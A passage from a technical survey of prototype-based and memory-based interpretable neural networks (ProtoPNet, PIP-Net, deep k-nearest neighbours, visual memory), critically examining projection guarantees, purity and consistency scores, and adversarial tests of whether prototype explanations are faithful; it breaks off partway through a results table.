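where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Ignoring ε, squared distances of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 give scores of 4.6, 2.4, 0.69 and 0.10. One very close match therefore counts for much more than several vague ones. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with the head of that species scored 3.954, and the best match with the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

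Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. The last layer computes a total for each species as a weighted sum of the prototypes' scores. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, one prototype of that species matched the head with a score of 6.499 and another matched the wing with 4.392. If both had a weight of 1, together they would add about 10.9 to the woodpecker's total.

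Training has three stages, which can be repeated:

1. The encoder and the prototypes learn together, while the last layer stays fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.
2. Projection moves each prototype onto the closest training patch of its species.
3. The last layer learns alone, with a penalty that pushes the weights for other species towards zero. The network then relies less on ruling species out, unlike the digit classifier.

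The first stage adds two terms to the classification error. The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image's closest patch and the closest prototype of its own species, averaged over the training images. The separation cost is the negative of the corresponding distance to the closest prototype of any other species. Lowering both terms moves patches closer to prototypes of the right species and away from those of other species.

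Training of this kind can create groups that an ordinary network lacks. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) compares a standard classifier with a version retrained around prototypes, using scans of a ceramic material for aircraft and spacecraft. Low-contrast and high-contrast patches are separate in maps of both networks' feature vectors, but coherent groups around individual prototypes appear only after retraining. Searching the standard network for the neighbours of a typical defect might therefore return a less consistent set.

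But the cluster cost can be low even if all ten prototypes of a species show the same part, because each image needs only one patch near one prototype. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that prototypes tend to drift towards the most distinctive region unless something keeps them apart. An explanation with ten pictures may then repeat the same piece of evidence, such as the head, ten times.

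ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the same encoder without prototypes to 3.5 points below it, depending on the encoder. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a person checking a decision would have three times as many prototypes to look at.

### What projection guarantees

After projection, a prototype is exactly the feature vector of a training patch, so a reader can view that patch directly instead of searching for the closest example or relying on a decoder to draw the prototype.

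Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers, so Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. For an image that the network classified correctly before projection, the theorem requires that each prototype move only a small fraction of its distance to the image's closest patch, and that this patch remain the closest one afterwards. The total for the correct species can then fall, and the total for any other species can rise, by at most the same fixed amount. If the correct species was ahead by at least twice that amount, the network still classifies the image correctly.

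For m prototypes per species, the fixed amount is m × log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)], where δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the prototypes may move. The product in brackets is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes the required lead is more than 2 × 10 × log 2, or 13.9. After the softmax, the correct species must therefore have been over a million times as probable as the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe this condition as "some confidence", which seems an understatement. The theorem also assumes that prototypes have zero weight for other species, but that weight is −0.5 when the network first reaches the projection stage.

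The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so many less certain predictions may also stay the same after projection. Comparing accuracy before and after would show how many do. Projection could still change what a prototype means, which neither the theorem nor this comparison measures. For example, a learned vector might lie midway between red throats and grey ones, and projection would move it to one or the other.

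The guarantee also covers only the feature vector, not the picture that people see. To draw a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, then cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The rectangle is only an estimate of which pixels mattered. *ProtoMask* (2025) reduces this uncertainty by restricting each picture to a part of the object, such as the head, that is found in advance.

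A network can use real training patches as prototypes and still classify badly. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports a test of ProtoPNet on 668 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings. On average, an X-ray with a finding scored higher than one without it 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing a doctor the X-ray patch behind each prototype would not have made those predictions more useful.

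### The nearest neighbours of three prototypes

Chen and colleagues also did their own nearest-neighbour check, showing the closest patches in the training and test images for three prototypes. The patches closest to the first prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses. Those closest to the second are all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and those closest to the third are feet of a gull. They state that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same concept and mostly come from the prototype's own species.

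This gallery has two advantages over MemDPC's. It includes test images, and it ranks patches by the same distance the network uses to decide, so the top-ranked patches are those that give the prototype its highest scores.

Three prototypes out of 2,000 are still a tiny sample. If the researchers had chosen them at random, finding all three coherent would give 95% confidence that more than 37% of the prototypes are coherent. But the main paper does not describe how they chose them, and it gives no count to support the word "generally".

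Agreement on the species is also weaker evidence than agreement on the part, because the cluster and separation costs directly reward species agreement and use no information about heads, wings or feet. The fair control here would be random patches from the same species.

ProtoPNet can also use the check to prune prototypes automatically. Prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species usually show background, such as leaves or sky, so it removes them. This makes the remaining prototypes look better on the same check, because the ones that failed are gone. Pruning could also miss a background that goes with one species. If most albatross photographs show the sea, a prototype of waves would have neighbours from a single species and stay in the network.

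Chen and colleagues contrast their method with finding the images that activate a filter in an ordinary network and treating those images as its prototypes. They argue that such prototypes take no part in the computation, so explanations based on them may not be faithful to the decision. The difference is real but can be overstated, since a transformer's feed-forward keys also take part in the computation. With projection, however, one of the examples is identical to the entry.

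### Which property of the patch matters

The feature vector for a patch of a bird's throat may reflect the patch's colour, shape, texture and position next to the beak, and a new patch's vector could be close to it because of any of these. Projection identifies the original patch exactly but does not show which of its properties produce the match.

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ProtoPool, a later network in which species can share prototypes. ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. The match can hardly be based on colour, but the two pictures do not show what it is based on.

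One method gives each prototype several patches. Each prototype is a ball in feature space, with a centre and a radius that training adjusts. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, and patches outside it score lower the further they are from the centre. The network displays the training patches inside the ball, so it needs no projection step. It discards any ball that contains no training patches.

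This is a nearest-neighbour gallery built into the decision. Unlike an ordinary gallery, it also shows that any difference between patches inside the ball is irrelevant to the prototype, at least for those patches. For example, if a red throat and a grey throat are both inside the ball, swapping one for the other cannot change that prototype's score.

ProtoPNet's prototype for a male ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, which distinguishes males from females, so a reader would naturally label it "red throat". The corresponding ball, from a separately trained network, contains patches with both red and grey throats. These patches seem to share a grey head and the transition to a white breast. The "red throat" label would therefore have been wrong for the second network, but ProtoPNet could still have relied on red.

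Ma and colleagues report similar accuracy with balls and with single patches, for example 77.9% and 78.0% with one encoder. The size of the balls affects accuracy more. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes and a starting radius of 4, only 61 balls contained any training patches, and accuracy was 81.5% after removing the rest. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 balls contained training patches, and accuracy was 85.2%. If the balls are too large, however, the patches inside them may have little in common.

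The researchers also recruited people online and showed them the pictures explaining a network's two most probable species, then asked which species it had predicted. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single patches, while guessing would give 50%. This is a clear improvement, but participants' understanding was still modest. The two sets of questions also came from different networks, so they may not have been equally hard.

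Seeing several patches makes it easier to guess the property they share, but the guess still depends on what a person notices. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some properties, such as certain kinds of tissue in a mammogram, have no name. Another approach is to separate the properties before the comparison. According to *OPAL* (2026), a network called LucidPPN tries to do this for colour and shape, but it needs a separate model to find the parts of the object first.

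### Networks that keep real examples

A network can also store the training examples themselves instead of learning prototypes and tying them to examples. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) did this with trained classifiers in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. They recorded the feature vector of every training example at every layer. For a new input, they retrieved the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and counted their labels.

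For each candidate label, the method counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for a separate set of examples whose labels are known. Suppose a four-layer network for traffic signs is given a new image, and 270 of the image's 300 neighbours are stop signs. The label "stop sign" then has a count of 30. If 150 of 850 known examples have counts of at least 30 for their correct labels, the score for "stop sign" is 150/850, or about 18%. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and Papernot and McDaniel call that score the prediction's credibility.

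Accuracy hardly changed on three datasets, going from 99.2% to 99.1% for handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% for house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% for traffic signs. The neighbours were more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the digit classifier received letters, its own average confidence was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%.

The neighbours can also differ from layer to layer. Papernot and McDaniel altered images slightly so that the network misclassified them, and found that the neighbours in early layers often still had the correct label. For digits altered by one method, the network was right 0.7% of the time, while a vote among the neighbours was right 94.4% of the time. With another method, the vote was right only 16.8% of the time.

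In their best-known example, an image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", which earlier researchers had presented as evidence of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones. Many also showed a ball of similar colour in the air, and the players often wore white or held their arms in a similar way. Any of these properties could explain the match, so the neighbours alone do not show which one did.

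Papernot and McDaniel tested one of them by cropping the ball out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were all white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on green lawns. The ball therefore mattered, though this does not rule out an effect of skin colour. The original neighbours alone could not have shown whether either feature affected the prediction. They were bound to show basketball players because they came only from the class that the classifier had predicted, and the classifier had made its decision without using them.

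Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They computed feature vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which cover 1,000 classes, with the fixed encoders DINOv2 and CLIP, and stored them with their labels. A new photograph gets its label from a vote among its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Each neighbour's vote has weight 1/(2 + its rank), so the second and third neighbours together outweigh the first if they share a label.

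With DINOv2, this gave the right label for 83.6% of ImageNet's validation images. A conventional linear classifier on the same feature vectors reached 86.3%. In return, anyone can change what the memory contains without retraining:

- **Adding.** The researchers added 64 new classes and classified about 87% of the new images correctly. Accuracy on the original classes changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.
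- **Deleting.** Removing a photograph from the memory ends its influence on the vote completely. Any influence it had on the encoder's own training remains.
- **Reducing an entry's weight.** The researchers counted how often each entry had contributed to a wrong answer on the training images. Giving the worst entries less weight raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%.

Each entry in such a memory represents one known photograph with one known label. The open question is why the encoder places a new photograph near a given entry. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures that contain several objects. The nearest neighbour usually showed just one of the objects with DINOv2, while the neighbours tended to combine several with CLIP. The memory held the same photographs in both cases, so the difference came from the encoders. The researchers chose these pictures by hand, so it is unclear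 how general the pattern is.

The researchers also selected at random four photographs that the memory had misclassified, each with its five nearest neighbours. All the neighbours looked reasonable, even where the labels did not. In one case, the label was "bow tie" and the prediction was "unicycle". The sample is small, and the researchers judged the neighbours themselves. Such neighbours help find doubtful labels, which an explanation based only on the predicted class would not reveal.

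The most accurate version is less transparent, because its answer no longer comes from a vote that someone can recount. The researchers showed the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, and let it choose the label. Accuracy rose to 88.5%. Without the neighbours it was 69.6%, so they clearly influenced the answer.

### Tracing an entry to the text that changed it

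The traceable entries in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* fall between stored examples and learned entries. Each memory layer has 262,144 of them. As the model reads, it matches each token's query vector with the keys, retrieves eight values and adjusts them to better predict the next token.

In the test with the hidden six-digit number, the model read the text four times and then had to produce 964876. Of the 16 entries it retrieved from two layers for the first digit, only seven had last stored the correct token. Four had stored digits from other hidden numbers, and five came from unrelated phrases. For the second digit, 13 of the 16 were correct.

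Researchers can trace only the last change to an entry. Each update adds a correction to the entry's existing contents, and when several tokens change the same entry at once, the model averages their corrections. An entry labelled with the digit 6 may therefore still contain traces of earlier text.

How much an entry matters also depends on a gate g between 0 and 1. The layer combines the retrieved value v̂ with a value v computed directly from the current token:

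output = g v̂ + (1 − g)v

In a Wikipedia article about a company that was not in the training data, the gate in a higher layer rose mainly at rare names, such as those of the founders, while the gate in a lower layer was high almost everywhere. When the researchers added the memory to models with unrestricted attention, the gates stayed close to zero. The entries in those models would be just as easy to trace, but they would explain very little of the output.

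### How often the nearest entry explains the decision

Explanations usually show one or a few similar cases, but the network may combine hundreds. In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) measured how often the nearest entry alone gives the same answer as the whole network.

The network has 1,000 learned entries for handwritten digits. Each entry has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image without a decoder. Each entry also has a learned weight for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the largest weight is the entry's class. In the basic version of the model, an entry's influence on the decision is proportional to e^(β × cosine), where cosine is the cosine similarity between the entry and the input image. The larger β is, the more the nearest entry dominates the decision.

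The network's answer can differ from the label of the nearest entry. Suppose β is 18, the nearest entry is a 4 with a cosine of 0.90, and two entries for 9 each have a cosine of 0.88. Each 9 has e^(−0.36), or about 70%, of the influence of the 4. Together they have about 140%, so the network answers 9, and a picture of the nearest entry would be a misleading explanation of that answer.

The trained network classified 96% of test digits correctly. Its answer matched the class of the nearest entry for about 98% of all test digits. The two matched about 99% of the time when the network was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong.

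High accuracy alone would explain much of the overall figure, since two unrelated classifiers that are each right 96% of the time would agree on at least 92% of digits. The 70% is better evidence that the nearest entry reflects how the network decides, because an unrelated classifier would seldom make the same mistakes.

But it also means that the nearest entry does not account for about three in ten errors, and errors are often the decisions that people most want explained. Among 10,000 digits, the network would make about 400 errors, and the nearest entry would disagree with about 120 of them and with about 96 of the 9,600 correct answers. So when the two disagree, the network is wrong roughly half the time. A user could treat disagreement as a warning, and should look at more than one entry in those cases.

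These figures only measure whether the nearest entry and the answer have the same class. If both are 4, we still don't know whether the match depended on the open top, the slant or the thickness of the stroke. The task was also simple, and agreement could be much lower for photographs or for networks that add up many weak similarities.

### The designs compared

The table includes MemDPC as an example of a memory that people read only after training.

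| Design | Is the entry a real example? | Does it take part in the decision? | What remains to be interpreted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemDPC | No | Mostly only during pre-training, with weights that do not depend on resemblance | What the entry represents and when the network uses it |
| Decoded prototypes of Li and colleagues | No, but training keeps it close to one | Yes, through its distance from the input | Which classes it affects, and what the decoder adds to the picture |
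| ProtoPNet | Yes, a training patch after projection | Yes, through its best match in the image | Which property of the patch matters |
| Balls of Ma and colleagues | No, but it contains several training patches | Yes, through its best match in the image | What the patches have in common |
| Neighbour vote of Papernot and McDaniel | Yes | Yes, with one vote per neighbour at each layer | Why each layer places it near the input |
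| Visual memory of Geirhos and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with a vote weighted by rank | Why the encoder places it near the input |
| *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* | No, but its last change can be traced to particular tokens | Yes, to the extent that the gate is open | What earlier changes left in it |
| Learned digits of Thériault and Tantari | No | Yes, together with the other entries | Which features of the digit matter, and what happens when several entries compete |

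## Scores for what the retrieved neighbours share

Even when a prototype is tied to a real patch, someone has to look at its nearest neighbours and decide what they have in common. Counting labels can replace part of this judgement. If people have marked the beak, wings and tail in every photograph, a program can count how many of an entry's retrieved patches show each part. It can do this for thousands of entries and will give the same counts each time it is run, but it can only detect shared features that people have labelled.

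Most of this work uses CUB, the collection of bird photographs on which Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with points that mark 15 body parts.

### Purity

Purity is the share of an entry's retrieved neighbours that carry the most common label among them. If n_ℓ of the k neighbours carry label ℓ, then

purity = max over labels ℓ of n_ℓ / k

Nauta and colleagues introduced the purity measure in 2023 together with PIP-Net, an image classifier in which each prototype is one channel of the encoder's output. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalized Interpretability* that a softmax over the channels at each image position pushes every patch to belong to a single prototype. The classifier takes each prototype's highest activation anywhere in the image and adds these up using non-negative weights. People interpret a prototype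 by looking at the ten training patches that activate it most, and purity is calculated from the same ten.

Take ten retrieved patches, of which seven show a head, two show a wing and one shows only background. Their purity is 7/10, or 0.7. The score for a shorter list depends on the order of the patches:

| Patches, closest first | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| five heads, wing, head, background, head, wing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
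| wing, head, wing, two heads, background, four heads | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the second row, "wing" is the most common label among the top three patches, so a reader who saw only those three would give the entry a different name.

Short lists also score higher by chance. If heads, wings and background were equally common in the pool, randomly chosen patches would average a purity of 0.63 in lists of three, 0.56 in lists of five and 0.49 in lists of ten. Ten random patches would reach 0.7 only about 6% of the time, whereas 0.67 is a common score for three.

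Coarser labels raise purity without changing the patches. If "head" and "wing" both become "bird", the ten patches score 0.9. If annotators had instead divided the seven heads into three beaks, two crowns and two throats, the score would be 0.3. Coarser labels raise the chance level too, from an average of 0.24 for ten random patches with 15 equally common labels to 0.62 with two. Purity also depends on whether background counts as a label. Eight patches of leaves and two of heads score 0.8 if it does, but 0.2 if only body parts count.

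Michalski and colleagues list average purity on CUB for several networks with a ResNet-50 encoder. PIP-Net scored 0.63 and ProtoPNet 0.44. ProtoTree, which classifies an image through a sequence of prototype comparisons, scored 0.13. Random patches would score higher than that if the 15 parts were equally common, so many of ProtoTree's patches probably contain no marked part. With a newer encoder, PIP-Net's purity rose to 0.92, a larger gain than that from switching from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net.

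### Consistency and stability

Purity can't detect when an entry's ten best patches all show heads but the next hundred show wings. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two further scores that use the test images of a prototype's class. Consistency measures whether the prototype matches the same body part in different images. Stability measures whether it still matches that part when the image changes slightly.

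For a prototype p and an image x, let O_p(x) be the set of marked parts inside the region that matches p best. Let q_p(ℓ) be the share of the class's test images for which this set contains part ℓ. With a cut-off t, the scores can take this form:

consistency = share of prototypes for which max over ℓ of q_p(ℓ) ≥ t

stability = share of prototype-image pairs for which O_p(x) = O_p(x + noise)

The noise is a small random number added to each pixel value. If t is 80% and a species has 30 test images, a prototype that lands on the head in 24 of them counts as consistent, while one that lands there in 23 adds nothing to the score. A network with many nearly consistent prototypes can therefore score very low.

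The size of the region matters too, because a larger region contains more parts. A region covering the whole bird would contain the head in almost every image, with or without noise, so it would do well on both measures without singling out any part.

*OPAL* gives both scores, as percentages, for seven networks on CUB. The table also includes the purity figures for ResNet-50 encoders where Michalski and colleagues list them.

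| Network | Purity | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.44 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 0.13 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool | 0.35 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 0.63 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | not listed | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | not listed | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Many of these figures come from earlier publications whose networks may differ in other ways, so only large differences mean much. Even so, the measures clearly give conflicting results. ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet so that classes can share them, has almost the same purity as ProtoPNet but only a third of its consistency. Its best matches seem to be as uniform as ProtoPNet's, while its matches in ordinary test images are more mixed. Its stability is no lower, which is possible because a prototype can match a different part in each image and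 still stay in the same place when noise is added.

The OPAL network fixes its prototypes before training by assigning each species five coordinates of the network's output. The network then learns to make the correct species' coordinates large. As in PIP-Net, the coordinates compete at each position in the image, and each keeps its highest value across positions. The closest thing to a memory entry is therefore the row of learned weights that computes each coordinate.

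OPAL came second on both measures. Its lead over PIP-Net in consistency is negligible, at 0.7 percentage points, or seven of OPAL's 1,000 prototypes. LucidPPN's much higher consistency may partly reflect its training, which uses part masks from a separate model. These masks resemble the labels used to compute the score, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for a network trained without part information.

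Classification accuracy can't replace these measures. When the researchers removed the competition between coordinates and averaged each coordinate over the image instead of taking its highest value, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

OPAL was also trained on photographs of cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but neither score could be computed for these four collections because only the bird photographs have part labels. The paper relies on galleries for them instead. Scoring them would require someone to label parts such as headlights, ears and petals in thousands of photographs.

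### Retraining three networks under the same conditions

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same encoder and the same training and test images. All three had low consistency on CUB. PIP-Net's was slightly higher, but still well below the purity its developers had reported. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype may represent one coherent concept in a single image but typically corresponds to several across the test set.

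This fits the suspicion that the top ten patches are more uniform than the rest, but two other changes could also have lowered the scores. PIP-Net normally divides an image into a 28 × 28 grid, while the retrained version used 7 × 7, so each cell covered 16 times the area.

Schlinge and colleagues also changed the formula for consistency. They calculate how often each part falls inside a prototype's region, then average these shares instead of taking the largest. If the average includes only parts that the prototype has covered at least once, a prototype that lands on the head in 99 images and on the wing in one scores 50%, the same as one that divides its matches equally between the two. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always lands on the beak alone scores less than 7%. Either version is therefore likely to give low scores, even to prototypes that a person could easily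 name.

Their findings about background don't depend on this formula. ProtoPNet's pruning step, which uses species labels to find background prototypes, removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes in the retrained network. The remaining prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Counting species labels was a poor way to find background prototypes.

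### Splitting mixed prototypes

Michalski and colleagues wanted to repair prototypes that combine two concepts, such as a head and a wing. They developed their method on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from 26 parts. The exact outline of every part is therefore known, so no annotator has to decide what a patch shows.

A prototype's pattern purity is 1/u, where u is the number of different combinations of parts among its ten best patches. One prototype responded to a red wing together with a leg in some patches and to a leg alone in others, so its pattern purity would be 1/2. Ordinary purity would be perfect if every patch contained a leg, so it would hide the mixture.

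Pattern purity has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how common each combination is. A prototype whose neighbours are nine heads and one wing scores 1/2, and so does one with five of each, although their ordinary purities are 0.9 and 0.5. A single stray patch can therefore halve the score of an otherwise uniform prototype. Reporting both measures would distinguish a prototype with one odd neighbour from one that combines two concepts.

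To split a prototype, Michalski and colleagues copy its channel and its class weights. A person or a program then sorts the prototype's patches into concept A and concept B. Further training makes one copy respond to A and the other to B, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The copies compete in the same softmax, so strengthening one weakens the other. Patches typical of other prototypes serve as a third group, to which neither copy should respond.

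On FunnyBirds, the first few splits raised pattern purity the most, and accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. On CUB, the researchers automatically selected ten prototypes whose patches formed clearly separate groups in feature space. Splitting these ten raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%.

They then tested the method with 54 people, 18 for each of three collections of photographs. Each group saw ten automatically selected prototypes, decided which were mixed, sorted the patches and judged the results of the split.

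| Photographs | Prototypes judged mixed | Splits judged more consistent | Agreement between people on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The program had picked the most suspicious prototypes, so the first column doesn't show how common mixed prototypes are. The second column may be too favourable, because participants judged a split based on their own sorting, and there was no sham split to show how often they would have reported an improvement anyway. Agreement on the pets was much lower, perhaps because some of those prototypes combined more than two concepts.

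Purity did not match human judgement for the bird prototypes. Prototypes selected in this way had an average purity of 0.84, so more than eight in ten of their patches typically showed the same part, but people still judged about nine in ten of the prototypes to be mixed. Colour may be part of the reason, since one of the paper's examples of a mixed prototype combines throats and heads of different colours.

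### Class labels for body sensors

Many kinds of data have no parts to mark, but each whole input has a label. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* to examine a network for smartwatch data. One encoder receives the wearer's pulse and another receives movement. Training compares the outputs of both encoders with the same 10,000 learned prototypes and uses no activity or stress labels.

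Afterwards, the researchers retrieved the recordings closest to each prototype and checked their labels. They report these figures, in per cent, as class purity:

| Label | Sensor | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving or stationary, daily life | movement | 83.6 | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Moving or stationary, daily life | pulse | 79.8 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Stressed or not, daily life | movement | 42.0 | 23.9 | 9.2 |
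| Stressed or not, daily life | pulse | 36.6 | 16.3 | 4.6 |
| Stressed or not, planned sessions | movement | 53.7 | 33.1 | 13.3 |
| Stressed or not, planned sessions | pulse | 64.9 | 45.6 | 27.4 |

These figures are probably the share of prototypes whose neighbours all carry the same label. They can't be purities in the sense used for PIP-Net. With only two possible labels, the more common one always accounts for at least half the neighbours, so purity can't be below 50%. Requiring every neighbour to match is a stricter test, and it becomes harder to pass as the list grows. The earlier list of seven heads, two wings and one background patch would fail, although its purity is 0.7.

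The chance level again depends on how common the labels are. If 60% of recordings were unstressed, ten random recordings would all have the same label about 0.6% of the time. The daily-life figures of 9.2% and 4.6% would be well above chance, although the great majority of prototypes still have mixed neighbours. If 85% of recordings showed a stationary wearer, ten random recordings would all agree about 20% of the time. The reported figure for movement is 70.1%.

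Mao and colleagues call the purity scores strong and conclude that the prototypes organise the recordings into meaningful groups. This seems right for activity but overstated for stress. Their gallery shows only the three nearest recordings for each of several groups of prototypes, and judging by the table, the ten nearest would probably look much less uniform.

Neighbours could also share a stress label simply because they come from the same session. The planned sessions involved only 15 people, and the researchers cut each session into one-minute recordings. Clips from one source video in the MemDPC gallery pose the same problem. Allowing only one recording per person in each list would rule this out.

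Some scores need no labels. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, present a benchmark for prototypes that represent whole inputs, such as time series. The benchmark groups the feature vectors into clusters and uses the clusters as a baseline for judging the prototypes. They measure cluster quality with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 3, the score is 0.67.

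A high silhouette score means a group is compact and well separated, but people may still be unable to say what its members share. Monke and colleagues define coherence as agreement with what users already know, and they leave it out of their automatic benchmark because they think it requires user studies.

### Grouping tokens by the keys they use

In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) grouped inputs that match similar sets of keys, rather than retrieving the inputs that match one key. This is easy in their language model because its feed-forward layers receive only the current token's fixed vector, without any context. A token such as "Paris" therefore matches a given key equally well in every sentence.

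The keys can only receive the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary as inputs, so every possible input can be ranked for any key, with no need to choose a retrieval pool. However, the design makes the model worse at predicting text. With 737 million parameters, its perplexity on a collection of web pages was 22.1, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size (lower is better).

For each token, Jaiswal and colleagues listed how strongly it matched every key in a layer. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group tokens with similar lists. In the first layer, the clusters included punctuation marks, personal names and places. A measure of clustering was high in all 24 layers, with a slight dip in the middle.

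The clusters show that similar tokens use similar keys, but not that any single key represents places. Place names could share 50 keys, each of which also matches many other words. To score individual keys, one could label every token and compute the purity of each key's top matches.

Such clusters may not require learned keys. A token's matches are its dot products with the keys. If the coordinates of K random keys are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/K, then the expected squared distance between two tokens' lists of matches equals the squared distance between their original vectors. Tokens whose original vectors are close would therefore have similar lists even with random keys. Clustering the original vectors, or repeating the analysis with random keys, would show how much the learned keys add.

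### Properties that the labels do not record

A coherent entry can score badly when the labels do not record the property its neighbours share. If a collection labels only parts, a prototype that matches red throats, red wings and red crowns equally often would have a purity of about 0.33, although it clearly responds to red. A prototype that matches only heads would score 1.0 whether the heads are all yellow or vary in colour, so the score supports the label "head" but not "yellow head". Texture, pose and lighting raise the same problem.

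A shortcut can also produce a high score. If most photographs of a species show the bird perched and facing left, a prototype that responds to a position in the image will usually land on the head. Its consistency could be high even though it doesn't respond to heads themselves. Mirroring the images would help expose this, because the head would move to the other side. Background shortcuts are easier to detect with part labels than with class labels. The wave prototype from the albatross example would have perfect class purity, but its patches would contain no body part.

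None of these scores measures an entry's effect on the output. In the retraining experiment by Schlinge and colleagues, PIP-Net started with 2,048 prototypes, but on average only 858 had a nonzero weight for any bird species at the end. The other 1,190 could have perfect purity without affecting any classification. An average over all 2,048 would mostly describe these unused prototypes, so studies should at least report purity separately for the prototypes with nonzero weights.

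Jaiswal and colleagues measured effects on the output only for all feed-forward layers together. Halving the layers' contribution reduced accuracy from 36% to 11% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but only from 52% to 50% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with two possible answers. They take results like these as evidence that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning, but the model was already close to guessing on Winogrande, so its score had little room to fall. The experiment also can't show whether the keys shared by place names affect what the model writes about places. Testing that would require changing those keys alone.

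## Perturbed images and substituted prototypes

Part labels can show which body part an entry matches in ordinary photographs, but not which features of the photograph produce the match. To find out, researchers have added noise to images, replaced prototypes with pictures of something else, and retrained networks so that different images rank as the closest matches. If the pictures shown to a reader become absurd while the network's answers stay the same, the pictures were a poor guide to those answers.

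### The assumption behind the pictures

"This patch resembles that prototype" is only a useful explanation if a person can tell what kind of resemblance the network measured. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, therefore spelled out what ProtoPNet's explanations assume, which is that two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. This has two halves:

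- If the network rates two patches as similar, a person would find them similar too.
- If a person finds two patches similar, the network rates them as similar too.

If people and the network match patches for different reasons, a reader would have to interpret the feature vectors themselves, the numbers that the pictures were meant to replace.

Anyone who reads a memory entry through its neighbours assumes that the entry matches those images because of something visible in them. Someone who sees ten brick walls and writes down "brick walls" also assumes that the entry will match the next brick wall.

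The equivalence is stricter than a reader needs, because a label can be useful even if it has exceptions. A single counterexample refutes the equivalence, but in practice a reader needs to know how often it fails and under what conditions.

### Moving a head to the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three different encoders on the CUB bird photographs. They took test images that a network classified correctly and chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would maximise

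average similarity at the wrong place − average similarity at the original place

where the wrong place might be the bird's stomach. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The search took 40 small steps, and it altered only the patches that affected the two similarities.

The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, and the network still classified the species correctly. But the head prototype now matched the stomach best, in one case with a higher score than its original match to the head.

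A stomach doesn't look like a head, so this refutes the first half of the assumption. It is also an exception to the second half, because the stomach looks the same to a person with and without the noise, while the network scores the two versions very differently.

The printed examples all show the attack succeeding, but Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often it works. They took 200 random test images that the network had classified correctly and, for each image, tried to move the best match of each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They repeated the test after adversarial training, which trains a network on images with noise designed to cause mistakes.

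| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
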